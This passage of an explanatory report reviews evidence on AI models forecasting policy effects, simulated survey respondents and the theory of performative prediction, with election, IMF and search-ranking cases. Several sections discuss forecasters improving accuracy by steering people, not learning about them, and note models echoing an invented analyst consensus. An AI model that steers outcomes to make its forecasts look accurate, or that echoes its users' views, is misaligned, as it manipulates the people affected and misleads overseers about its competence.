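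More data from the same years would only make the adviser more confident of the wrong answer. Unlike a purely statistical model, a language model can reason about people's expectations, because its training text includes economic theory and accounts of earlier policies that failed. But if a policy is really new, the training text contains no account of how people adapt to it.

Predictions about small policy changes may be safer to rely on. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an argument by earlier economists that the public takes a long time to notice a modest change in policy, so past patterns continue to hold for a while. By this argument, a model trained on past data should predict the effects of a slightly higher interest rate more reliably than those of a new monetary system.

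There is also some evidence that more capable models are not necessarily better at anticipating a break with the past. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested forecasts of quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly stop, as in epidemics and financial bubbles. The more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of outcomes. In the strategy game Freeciv, civilisations' treasuries ended up below the models' 10th percentile about half the time at the longest horizons, instead of the expected one time in ten.

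### Simulated respondents

If past data don't show how people would react to a policy, a researcher can try to simulate them. The usual method is to give a language model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, and ask it to answer a question as that person would. Repeating this with many descriptions produces a simulated population. To estimate the effect of a message, the researcher shows it to one group of simulated people and not to another, then compares their average answers.

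An early success made this method popular. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. The 476 predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. But a correlation measures only whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones, so it could be perfect even if every prediction were three times too large. The result is useful for choosing between messages, but less useful for deciding whether any of them is worth paying for.

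In a 2024 paper now called *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues tried to simulate particular people. They based AI agents on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had the agents answer a long-running social survey. The agents' well-known 85% accuracy is relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, an agent that scores 85% gets 68% of them right. Agents given only demographic details scored about 70% on the same relative scale, so the interview added about 15 points.

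Later tests of such "digital twins" have been less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports the average results shown in the table. Accuracy measures how close the twins' answers are to the people's, as a share of the possible range.

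| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the differences between people. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across each person's answers to different questions. A model can do well on that measure just by giving popular answers. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which is a closer test of whether a model can predict who will support a law.

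The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for richer, better-educated and politically moderate people, and their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of their human counterparts. They also did better than their counterparts on questions with a correct answer, because they had too much knowledge. Even their average answers missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from a poll of ten people. The main tests used GPT-4.1, but newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

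Simulations seem to predict groups better than individuals. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found that personal histories helped a model match the overall spread of answers in a Dutch panel survey, especially on stable values, but that it still predicted individuals poorly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 83% and 81%. A simple demographic model scored 77%, so many of these differences can be predicted without a language model.

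### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A simulation can give realistic answers and still be wrong about what a policy changes. Suppose 70% of people get vaccinated without a payment and 75% with one. A model that predicts 72% in both cases is never off by more than three points, but it misses the payment's entire five-point effect.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports this problem in data from an experiment on climate messages with 59,508 people from 62 countries. Three language models predicted people's answers almost as accurately as regressions fitted to the human data. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about nine percentage points on average, twice the regressions' error. Choosing the instructions that gave the most realistic answers made the errors about effects larger in most cases.

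The errors were largest for what people did, rather than what they believed. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action. Among participants simulated by one of the models, it was 0.39, and 0.75 when the model was given certain instructions. The models apparently simulated people as if anyone who was persuaded would act accordingly. These were small, older models, so the size of the errors may be out of date.

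Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, looked at actual behaviour in two vaccination trials, in Ghana and Sweden. In the part of the Swedish trial kept for testing, a payment of 200 kronor (about $20) raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o came close with 4.2 points, but that was the figure in the published study, which may have been in its training data.

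The researchers then trained the models on a pilot sample of a fifth of each trial's participants. The predicted vaccination rates became realistic, but the models had mostly copied the pilot, including its chance errors. The payment's estimated effect in the pilot was 1.6 points, and the models trained only on the pilot predicted effects between 1.6 and 2.8 points. Across the five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for predicting that none of the treatments had an effect.

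Predicting only the direction of an effect is easier. *The AI interviewer* cites a test in which a model was about 78% accurate on 276 field experiments in economics. It also cites one in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on something else. A government borrowing a policy from abroad needs to know about interactions, because the policy may work differently at home.

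Many policies also come out of group discussions. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups discussing foreign-policy problems. The effects went in the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would get at least five right about 11% of the time.

### Asking for the effect directly

Researchers can also ask a model directly how large an effect will be, without simulating people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models couldn't search the web. They predicted each effect as a number, which Vivalt converted into standard deviations to make different outcomes comparable.

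The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Half of the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result, or about five points on a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Some of its error comes from chance variation in the studies. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For all but the oldest model, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time.

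This is the best evidence so far that AI can make causal forecasts. It doesn't contradict the vaccination results, because Vivalt tested much newer models on many more effects and used a different method. But 37 of the 39 studies Vivalt first selected were randomised, and Vivalt favoured studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast. The comparison also included no human forecasters, so we don't know whether an expert who read the same plans would have done as well.

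### From a trial to a whole country

A survey experiment typically measures what people say minutes after reading a message, whereas a law changes what people do for years, and officials, companies and courts all affect how it works. Even a perfect forecast of a trial's result can be wrong about a national policy. Suppose 10,000 people compete for 5,000 jobs, and a trial trains 100 of them. If 60 of the 100 find work, compared with about half of the others, the trial shows an effect of about ten percentage points. If the government then trains all 10,000 and the number of jobs stays the same, half of them will still find work, so the training doesn't raise the number of people in work. In practice, better skills might create some jobs, but the trial can't show how many.

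Trusting AI on national policies would require evidence from policies on that scale. When regions introduce a law at different times, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing them, and they could record an AI's predictions beforehand. Vivalt's original selection included two studies of roughly this kind, on school phone bans and on restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. A convincing test would need many more such studies, with results over several years and separate scores for unfamiliar policies, where the Lucas critique matters most.

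Economists have already checked other methods in a similar way. Social Finance, an organisation that works on job training, describes a project that compares trainees with similar people in tax and census records who had no training. The researchers first checked this method against randomised trials and are now using it to evaluate programmes. If AI forecasts passed the same kind of check, that would justify using them for similar programmes, but it would be little evidence that they could predict the effects of a new tax system.

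Testing AI on old laws would be quicker, but the models have probably read the results. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on about 40 well-known policy studies. Asked whether something rose, fell or did not change significantly, GPT-5.2 was right 94% of the time and GPT-4.1 52%. Only 39% of the models' answers were correct for a famous study in which fines for collecting children late from day care made parents come later. When the question included an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, average accuracy on the three-way questions fell from 72% to 34%, about the same as guessing. An AI adviser with this weakness could repeat the view of the officials who consult it.

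Testing a system on new laws prevents it from relying on remembered results, but a fair test needs many of them. If a system predicts the direction of an effect correctly 70% of the time, researchers would need about 50 unrelated policy changes for an 80% chance of showing that it does better than random guessing. Random guessing is also too easy a benchmark, because relatively few of the effects in Vivalt's sample were harmful, and someone who always predicted a small benefit would often be right. An AI adviser would have to do better than that rule to be worth consulting, and showing a smaller advantage takes even more cases.

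## How a published forecast changes its own outcome

Publishing a forecast can change what people do and so alter the outcome it predicted, an effect researchers call performativity. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates this with two hospital models. If one model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well, making the prediction false. If the other predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's resulting death makes the prediction true.

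Accuracy scores such as the Brier score do not measure how a forecast changes its own outcome. A forecaster who knows that people will react to a forecast therefore has to ask whether any published forecast can be accurate, and whether an accurate one is worth having.

### Morgenstern's objection

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible. Statistics had advanced quickly in the 1920s, and many economists hoped to use it to predict the economy. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, recounts Morgenstern's argument that if an institution with enough authority and reach publishes a forecast, people will act on it and change the outcome.

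For example, suppose an institute forecasts a high wheat price for next year. Farmers plant more wheat, and the price falls. If the institute allows for this and forecasts a lower price, farmers plant less, so it has to correct its forecast again, and so on. Better data on the wheat market wouldn't end this cycle. Morgenstern thought this was a basic difference between forecasting social events and natural ones. He also noticed that a forecaster with a monopoly would have more influence than one of several competitors.

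### Forecasts that come true anyway

A published forecast can change events and still come true, as long as people's reaction varies smoothly with the forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this for prices in 1954, and Herbert Simon showed it for elections in a separate paper that year. A published election forecast can attract voters to the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the expected loser (an underdog effect).

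Their argument uses a response function, R(p), which gives the outcome of publishing the forecast p. For a vote share, R(p) is the share after publication. For a yes-or-no event, it is the event's probability after publication. A forecast comes true if R(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

You can see why a fixed point must exist by drawing a square:

1. Put the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1.
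2. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. It contains all the points where the outcome equals the forecast.
3. Mark any point on the left edge, for the outcome that follows a forecast of 0. It can't lie below the diagonal, which starts at the bottom.
4. Mark any point on the right edge, for the outcome that follows a forecast of 1. It can't lie above the diagonal, which ends at the top.
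5. Join the two points without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The line has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast with that value will come true.

The proof fails if a tiny change in the forecast can cause a jump in the outcome. Suppose a war will break out unless a government sends peacekeepers, and the government sends them whenever the published probability of war exceeds 50%. Every forecast above 50% leads to peace, and every forecast of 50% or less leads to war, so none of them comes true.

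*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that John Muth built on the 1954 proofs when he introduced rational expectations to economics. It also reports that critics such as Henshel doubted that social reactions are smooth enough for the theorem to apply often. Sudden changes in reaction are certainly common where officials use cut-offs. Some US school districts, for example, give pupils extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level.

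### Revising a forecast until it comes true

The 1954 proofs show that an accurate forecast exists, but not how to find it. A forecaster who knew the response function R could find it by solving R(p) = p. Otherwise, the forecaster could try publishing a forecast, waiting for the result and using that result as the next forecast.

Suppose a health ministry forecasts every autumn what share of hospitals will run out of beds in winter. A more alarming forecast persuades more people to get vaccinated, which reduces the shortages:

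R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

If the ministry forecasts no shortages, 80% of hospitals run out of beds. Its experts know this and announce 80%, but so many people get vaccinated that only 40% run out. The ministry then uses each winter's result as its next forecast:

| Year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

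The forecasts approach the fixed point, 0.533, where 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.533 = 0.533. The response function has a slope of −0.5, so each forecast is half as far from the fixed point as the one before, and on the opposite side. The ministry's forecast becomes accurate, but more hospitals run out of beds than in the first year, when the forecast was 40 points too high.

Revision doesn't always work. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the share of drivers who will take a bridge instead of a tunnel, and drivers avoid whichever route they expect to be crowded:

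R(p) = 1 − p

If the service forecasts that 0.8 of the drivers will take the bridge, only 0.2 do. It then forecasts 0.2, and 0.8 take it. The forecasts swing between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would come true. The actual share falls by as much as the forecast rises (a slope of −1), so the error changes direction without shrinking. With a steeper slope, it would grow. The swings also depend on the service using each result as its next forecast. If it instead published the average of its last forecast and the last result, it would reach 0.5 in one step.

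### Models that change their own data

The economists of the 1950s had in mind a central forecast of a single figure or a set of prices. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and its developers regularly retrain it on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, extended the theory to such models. Its main example is a bank that charges customers more interest if its model gives them a high risk of default, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. Customers may also change their finances to look safer, so the model can affect the data it uses as well as the outcome it predicts.

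In this theory, the distribution map D(θ) takes the place of the response function. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes once the model is in use. The average error of model θ on those data is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

There are two ways to define a good model. A model is stable if, on the data that result from its use, no other model would predict better. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average error on the data that result from its own use.

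Developers can easily check stability by retraining the model on the new data and seeing whether they get the same model. But to check optimality, they would need to know how people would react to models that nobody has used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the available data never contradict it, even if a better model exists.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. Half of a bank's borrowers are risky and half are safe. If the model had no effect, 70% of the risky borrowers and 30% of the safe ones would default. For each percentage point that a borrower's predicted risk is above 50%, higher interest raises their real risk by a fifth of a point, and for each point below 50%, lower interest reduces it by the same amount.

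| Model | Predicted risk, risky group | Actual default rate | Brier score, all borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Retraining moves the bank's estimate from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and it converges quickly to 75%. The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The optimal model overestimates the risk by almost seven points, which harms the risky borrowers by making them default more often, and makes the safe ones default less often. Both groups become easier to predict, so the optimal model has a better (lower) Brier score than the stable one.

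### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and people don't react too strongly. The condition is:

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the least work it would take to turn one distribution into the other if they were piles of earth.
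- γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. If γ is large, new data will not move the best model far.
- β is an upper limit on how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error, which determines where retraining takes the model next.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

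When a forecaster predicts a single number and measures squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The hospital forecasts meet it because their sensitivity is 0.5, but the bridge forecasts don't because theirs is exactly 1. A system that fails the condition may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A second theorem shows that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when the reaction to predictions is weak. If the bank's predictions had a tenth of the effect they have in the example, the stable model would give the risky group a 70.4% risk and the optimal model 70.8%, a difference the bank could safely ignore.

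### Learning and steering

A forecaster with more influence has two ways to become more accurate: understanding people better, or making them more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two by splitting the performative risk. If φ is the current model and θ is a possible replacement, then:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures the new model's error in predicting how people behave now, and reducing it is called learning. The term in square brackets measures how much the error changes because people react to the new model, and reducing it is called steering.

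Suppose the bank replaces its stable model with the optimal one. The error on the current borrowers rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so the new model is no better at predicting them. The model's effect on borrowers then cuts the error by 0.0111, to 0.1833, which means the whole improvement comes from steering borrowers. An auditor who saw only that the bank's predictions had become more accurate might conclude that the bank understood its customers better.

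*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes how a video platform could do the same. The platform could reward creators for making similar videos so that their audiences become easier to predict, or it could recommend addictive videos to increase viewing.

### Performative power

How far a firm can steer people depends on how strongly they react to it. Hardt and colleagues call this the firm's performative power and define it as the largest average change it could cause:

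P = the maximum, over all actions f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a person's current data, such as how long they spend watching videos, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f. "Dist" is the difference between the two, and E is the average over random variation.

Suppose 40% of drivers use a navigation service, and the service could make at most half of them change route. If a changed route counts as 1 and an unchanged one as 0, the service's performative power over all drivers is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If a rival takes half of the service's users, leaving it with 20% of drivers, its performative power falls to 0.1, which fits Morgenstern's remark about competing forecasts.

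Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's gain from steering is at most a fixed multiple of its performative power. A firm with no power can only learn how people behave, much as a small farmer can only accept the market price of wheat. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, and the ability to personalise predictions increases it. Two firms with identical services have none, because customers of one can switch to the other. Real services are rarely identical, so competition will usually reduce a firm's power without removing it.

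The definition doesn't require knowing how a firm's algorithm works. An experiment that measures the effect of any one action gives a minimum for P. But P measures only the size of a change, so a health agency that persuades millions of people to get vaccinated also counts as powerful.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The proofs of 1954 left open whether a forecaster could find an accurate public forecast without knowing how people would react. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that this is always possible, with a reasonable amount of data and computing time, as long as the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the characteristics used to make the forecasts. The outcomes must also lie within a known range, and the forecaster must be able to try many times and choose between forecasts at random. The result holds even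 if a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in how people react.

One suitable method works as follows:

1. For each possible forecast between 0 and 1, add up the past errors for similar people who received similar forecasts.
2. Publish the forecast at which the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If past forecasts near 1 were not too high, publish 1 instead, and if those near 0 were not too low, publish 0.
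3. Observe the outcome, add the error to the record and repeat.
4. After n rounds, make each further forecast with one of the n rules used so far, picked at random.

This works because the method keeps its average errors small even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome that makes it most wrong. People reacting to the forecasts can't cause larger average errors than such an opponent could.

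The random choice solves the peacekeeping problem, at least formally. If the forecaster announces 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half, war follows half of the forecasts, so the average forecast matches the average outcome. But anyone who noticed the pattern could tell that war follows a forecast of 50% and peace follows 50.1%. Perdomo's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only tests of accuracy that treat nearly identical forecasts alike.

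The guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Even for the simplest test, whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, Perdomo's formula guarantees a gap of at most about 0.08 after 10,000 rounds, with 95% confidence. After 100 rounds, the limit is 0.79, which is too loose to guarantee much. The method would probably do better in practice, but it suits a school system with thousands of pupils better than a government forecasting wars.

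A deeper problem is that a calibrated forecast can be useless. Suppose that depositors believe a forecaster completely, so that a published 30% risk of a bank run produces a 30% risk. Then R(p) = p, and every forecast comes true. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p):

| Published risk of a run | Actual risk | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
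| 100% | 100% | 0 |

All five forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the 50% forecast scores worst and the 0% and 100% forecasts score perfectly. The 50% forecast therefore has the highest performative risk. A forecaster who gives every bank a 50% risk explains none of the variation in which banks fail. The forecaster will never find this mistake in the data, because half of the banks do fail. The forecast is stable because 50% is the best prediction for those banks.

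In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast, in the direction of 50%, so no single forecast is exactly right. Choosing at random between 50% and a slightly higher forecast is calibrated, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster sometimes has to steer the outcome. That is correct if accuracy is the only goal, but accuracy doesn't determine which outcome to steer toward. Announcing a 0% risk of failure for every bank saves them all, while announcing 100% makes them all fail, and both forecasts are perfectly accurate. Whether an AI forecaster would have a motive to prefer one of them is a separate question.

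### One forecaster, a stable response and repeated trials

The basic theory assumes, often unrealistically, that there is only one forecaster and that reusing the same model always produces the same data. The health ministry forecast 80% shortages but only 40% occurred, so some people might ignore its next warning, which would change the response function. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention recent work that models such a loss of trust. The Lucas critique raises a similar difficulty, since people also adapt to a policy once they understand it.

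The theory also doesn't specify how long people take to react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, but borrowers may need years to learn how a lending model works. If each round of retraining takes years, a method that needs dozens of rounds is impractical. Each round also uses an imperfect model on real people, which can be expensive or unethical.

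Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real dataset that records how a population responds to a range of models. Researchers instead test their methods on invented data, or on real data to which they add an invented reaction. Some studies have measured the effect of particular forecasts, but checking the condition for convergence requires knowing how strongly the population would respond to every possible change in the model. The theorems are therefore more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for certifying that a particular system is safe.

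A government that publishes a forecast only once can't use trial and error. It has to predict beforehand how people will react to the forecast. This is a causal prediction, and AI systems have so far shown only limited ability to make those.

### Several forecasters

When several organisations publish forecasts, each one's models affect the data the others train on. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) record these influences in a table in *The Reflexivity Threshold*. Each entry is an upper limit on how far one forecaster's best model can move when another forecaster's model changes by one unit. They then calculate the table's spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance can grow or shrink in the long run as it passes around the network. If this factor is below 1, retraining always converges to a single stable set of models.

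Suppose each forecaster can move every model, including its own, by up to 0.3 units. With three forecasters, the factor is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so retraining converges. A fourth raises the factor to 1.2, and convergence is no longer guaranteed, even though no forecaster has become more influential.

Whether retraining converges also depends on which forecasters influence which others. If four forecasters form a ring in which each affects only the next, by up to 0.8, the factor is 0.8 and retraining converges. An earlier condition combined all the influences into one total, which would be 1.6 here, too high to guarantee convergence.

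Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems above the threshold in which forecasters who see only their own data keep making avoidable errors for a long time, whatever method they use. These are worst cases, and other systems above the threshold may behave well. Piliouras and Yu found earlier that forecasting systems can become chaotic if forecasters update their models too aggressively.

### Slow reactions and outside events

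In a common model of memory, only a share α of people adjust to the latest forecast in each period, and the rest carry on as before. This can make forecasting easier. Suppose that 80% of drivers take the bridge and the navigation service announces that figure. If everyone reacts at once, the share drops to 20% and then keeps swinging between 80% and 20%. If only a quarter of drivers react each week, the share falls to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. As the service announces the new share each week, it falls to 57.5%, then 53.8%, and approaches 50% without swinging.

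But slow reactions also make early results misleading. The share falls by only 15 points in the first week, though it would eventually fall by 60 if the service kept announcing 80%. An official who judged a forecast's effect from early results would greatly underestimate it.

Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the forecast, such as a recession. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) therefore treats the data as a mixture of people's reactions to the forecast and outside influences that vary over time. No single model can stay stable or optimal under those influences, so Lee and Zrnic compare the forecaster with a target that moves as conditions change.

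*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the most general result. A single stable model may not exist or may take far too long to compute, so the forecaster instead chooses at random among all the models used so far. This mixture is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower average error on the same data.

In the peacekeeping example, a forecaster who always publishes the latest result alternates between 0% and 100% forever. One who starts at 0% and then publishes the average of all past results announces 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57% and so on, with ever smaller swings. Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of such forecasts approaches stability however people react.

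The method only has to ensure that the forecaster's long-run average error is no larger than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. Many standard training methods meet this condition, which may help explain why feedback between models and people doesn't get out of control more often. A version of the result also holds for any number of forecasters, and for people who remember every earlier model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same researchers, shows how to find a stable mixture while using few models on real people.

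This doesn't contradict the worst cases of Mahrous and Di Pietro, who compare each forecaster with the best model for each round. Farina and Perdomo compare the forecaster with one model used throughout, which is much easier to match when conditions keep changing. In the peacekeeping example, the mixture is stable even though every forecast is wrong by about 50 points.

Stability therefore prevents endless retraining but doesn't ensure accuracy. Researchers have found cases in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, as with the 50% forecast of bank runs. Farina and Perdomo write that it is an open problem which kinds of reaction would make stable models optimal too.

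## Measured cases of forecasts changing outcomes

It is hard to measure how much a forecast changes its own outcome, because nobody sees what would have happened without the forecast. Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimates of house values. If a house sells for close to its estimate, the buyer and seller may have relied on Zillow's figure, or Zillow may simply have estimated the value well. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why ordinary records usually can't separate these two explanations.

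A prediction's effect on an outcome is hard to measure because the model calculates the prediction from the same facts that influence the outcome. Suppose a bank's model, trained on old data, adds 4 percentage points to a customer's predicted risk of default for each missed payment, but the latest records show that the actual risk rises by 6. Economic conditions may have worsened, with the prediction having no effect. Alternatively, each missed payment could still add 4 points, with each point of predicted risk adding another half a point because the bank charges more interest. Both explanations fit the records equally well, however many customers the bank has. But if the bank switched to a model that added 8 points per missed payment, the actual risk would still rise by 6 points under the first explanation and would rise by 8 under the second.

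To tell such explanations apart, researchers need forecasts that vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

### Election forecasts and turnout

A small lead in the polls can mean a high probability of winning. In *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% with a margin of error of four points. Journalists used to call this a statistical tie, but the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning.

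In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested whether publishing a candidate's probability of winning discourages people from voting. They first showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. People told that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote expected a vote share of 56.5% on average, while those given the equivalent probability, an 87% chance of winning, expected 64.6%.

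The researchers then had 1,171 people play five rounds of a voting game. Each player started with $15, joined a team at random and saw the team's supposed chance of winning, which was also random. Voting for the team cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Compared with even odds, a 20-point advantage reduced voting by 3.4%, and a 40-point advantage reduced it by 6.9%.

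The odds were random, so they very probably caused the drop. It is less clear that real voters would react the same way, since the game had no campaign and little sense of civic duty. In the first experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw. Westwood and colleagues reply that people give up nothing by saying so. Urminsky and Shen found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people, but a sample that size could easily miss a small effect.

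Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the participants were underconfident rather than overconfident. Gelman saw no evidence for this, but the paper contains some, because people who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning put it at only 70%. They also overestimated the margin. The experiments don't show whether people stay at home because they expect a win or because they expect a landslide, so we can't tell which mistake matters more.

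Real elections provide some evidence too. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. But exit polls reflect votes already cast, so they remove much more doubt than a forecast does. In US surveys, people who expect an easy win for one side are about 2.5% less likely to vote, but they may also differ from other people in ways that affect turnout.

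Lower turnout changes a result only if one side's turnout falls more than the other's. In an evenly divided state, if 3.4% of Democrats stayed home and every Republican voted, the margin would shift by about 1.7 points. In 2016, forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by 0.7. The forecasting sites had mostly left-leaning audiences, so a larger effect on Democrats is plausible. Gelman says he doesn't know whether it decided the election, and nobody has shown that it did.

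A faulty forecast may have moved markets on election night in 2018. FiveThirtyEight's live model handled partial vote counts badly and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The error contained no information about the real result, so any market reaction to it would show the effect of the forecast itself. But traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them on their own.

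### Optimistic growth forecasts

It is hard for economists to test whether over-optimism causes recessions, because a growth forecast counts as too optimistic if growth falls short of it. Over-optimism and recessions will therefore go together even if nobody reads the forecast.

*On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) uses staff rotation at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to separate the effects of an optimistic forecast from those of a country's actual prospects. The "mission chiefs" who lead the IMF's country teams regularly move between countries, and some are habitually more optimistic than others. The study measured each chief's optimism using only the other countries the chief had covered. For a chief who had worked on Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, for example, it used the forecast errors for Albania and Thailand to predict how optimistic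 the Rwanda forecast would be. The arrival of an optimistic chief therefore raises a country's forecast for reasons that should be unrelated to its prospects.

In data from 1990 to 2016, overestimating average growth by one percentage point raised the chance of a recession three years later by about 8 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 25%. The American Economic Association's *The downside of great expectations* (2022) reports that, in the published version, the same error lowers growth three years later by about one point. The likely reason is that governments, companies and households borrow against income that never arrives. The researchers found no such effect in advanced economies, where banks and rating agencies publish many competing forecasts.

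After the IMF raises a forecast, growth is faster for about two years and slower from the fourth year onwards. An optimistic forecast could therefore seem to come true before it harms growth. However, this part of the analysis doesn't separate justified from unjustified optimism, so the forecasters may have correctly predicted the early growth rather than caused it.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The 8-point estimate combines the chiefs' optimism with a second indicator, the team's error for the following year. Using the chiefs' optimism alone gives 14 to 17 points for the full sample, and a test of whether the two indicators are valid failed in one of four versions. The IMF also does not assign chiefs entirely at random, since high-profile countries with IMF programmes tend to get experienced ones. An optimistic chief might also add to a country's later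 debt by giving its government more relaxed advice about its budget, though Beaudry and Willems find it hard to imagine that a chief's personality affects an economy except through the forecast.

### Search rankings and clicks

A search engine's ranking is in effect a forecast of which result the user wants. People may click on the top result because it is the best one or because it is at the top. The effect of position was at issue in 2017, when the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

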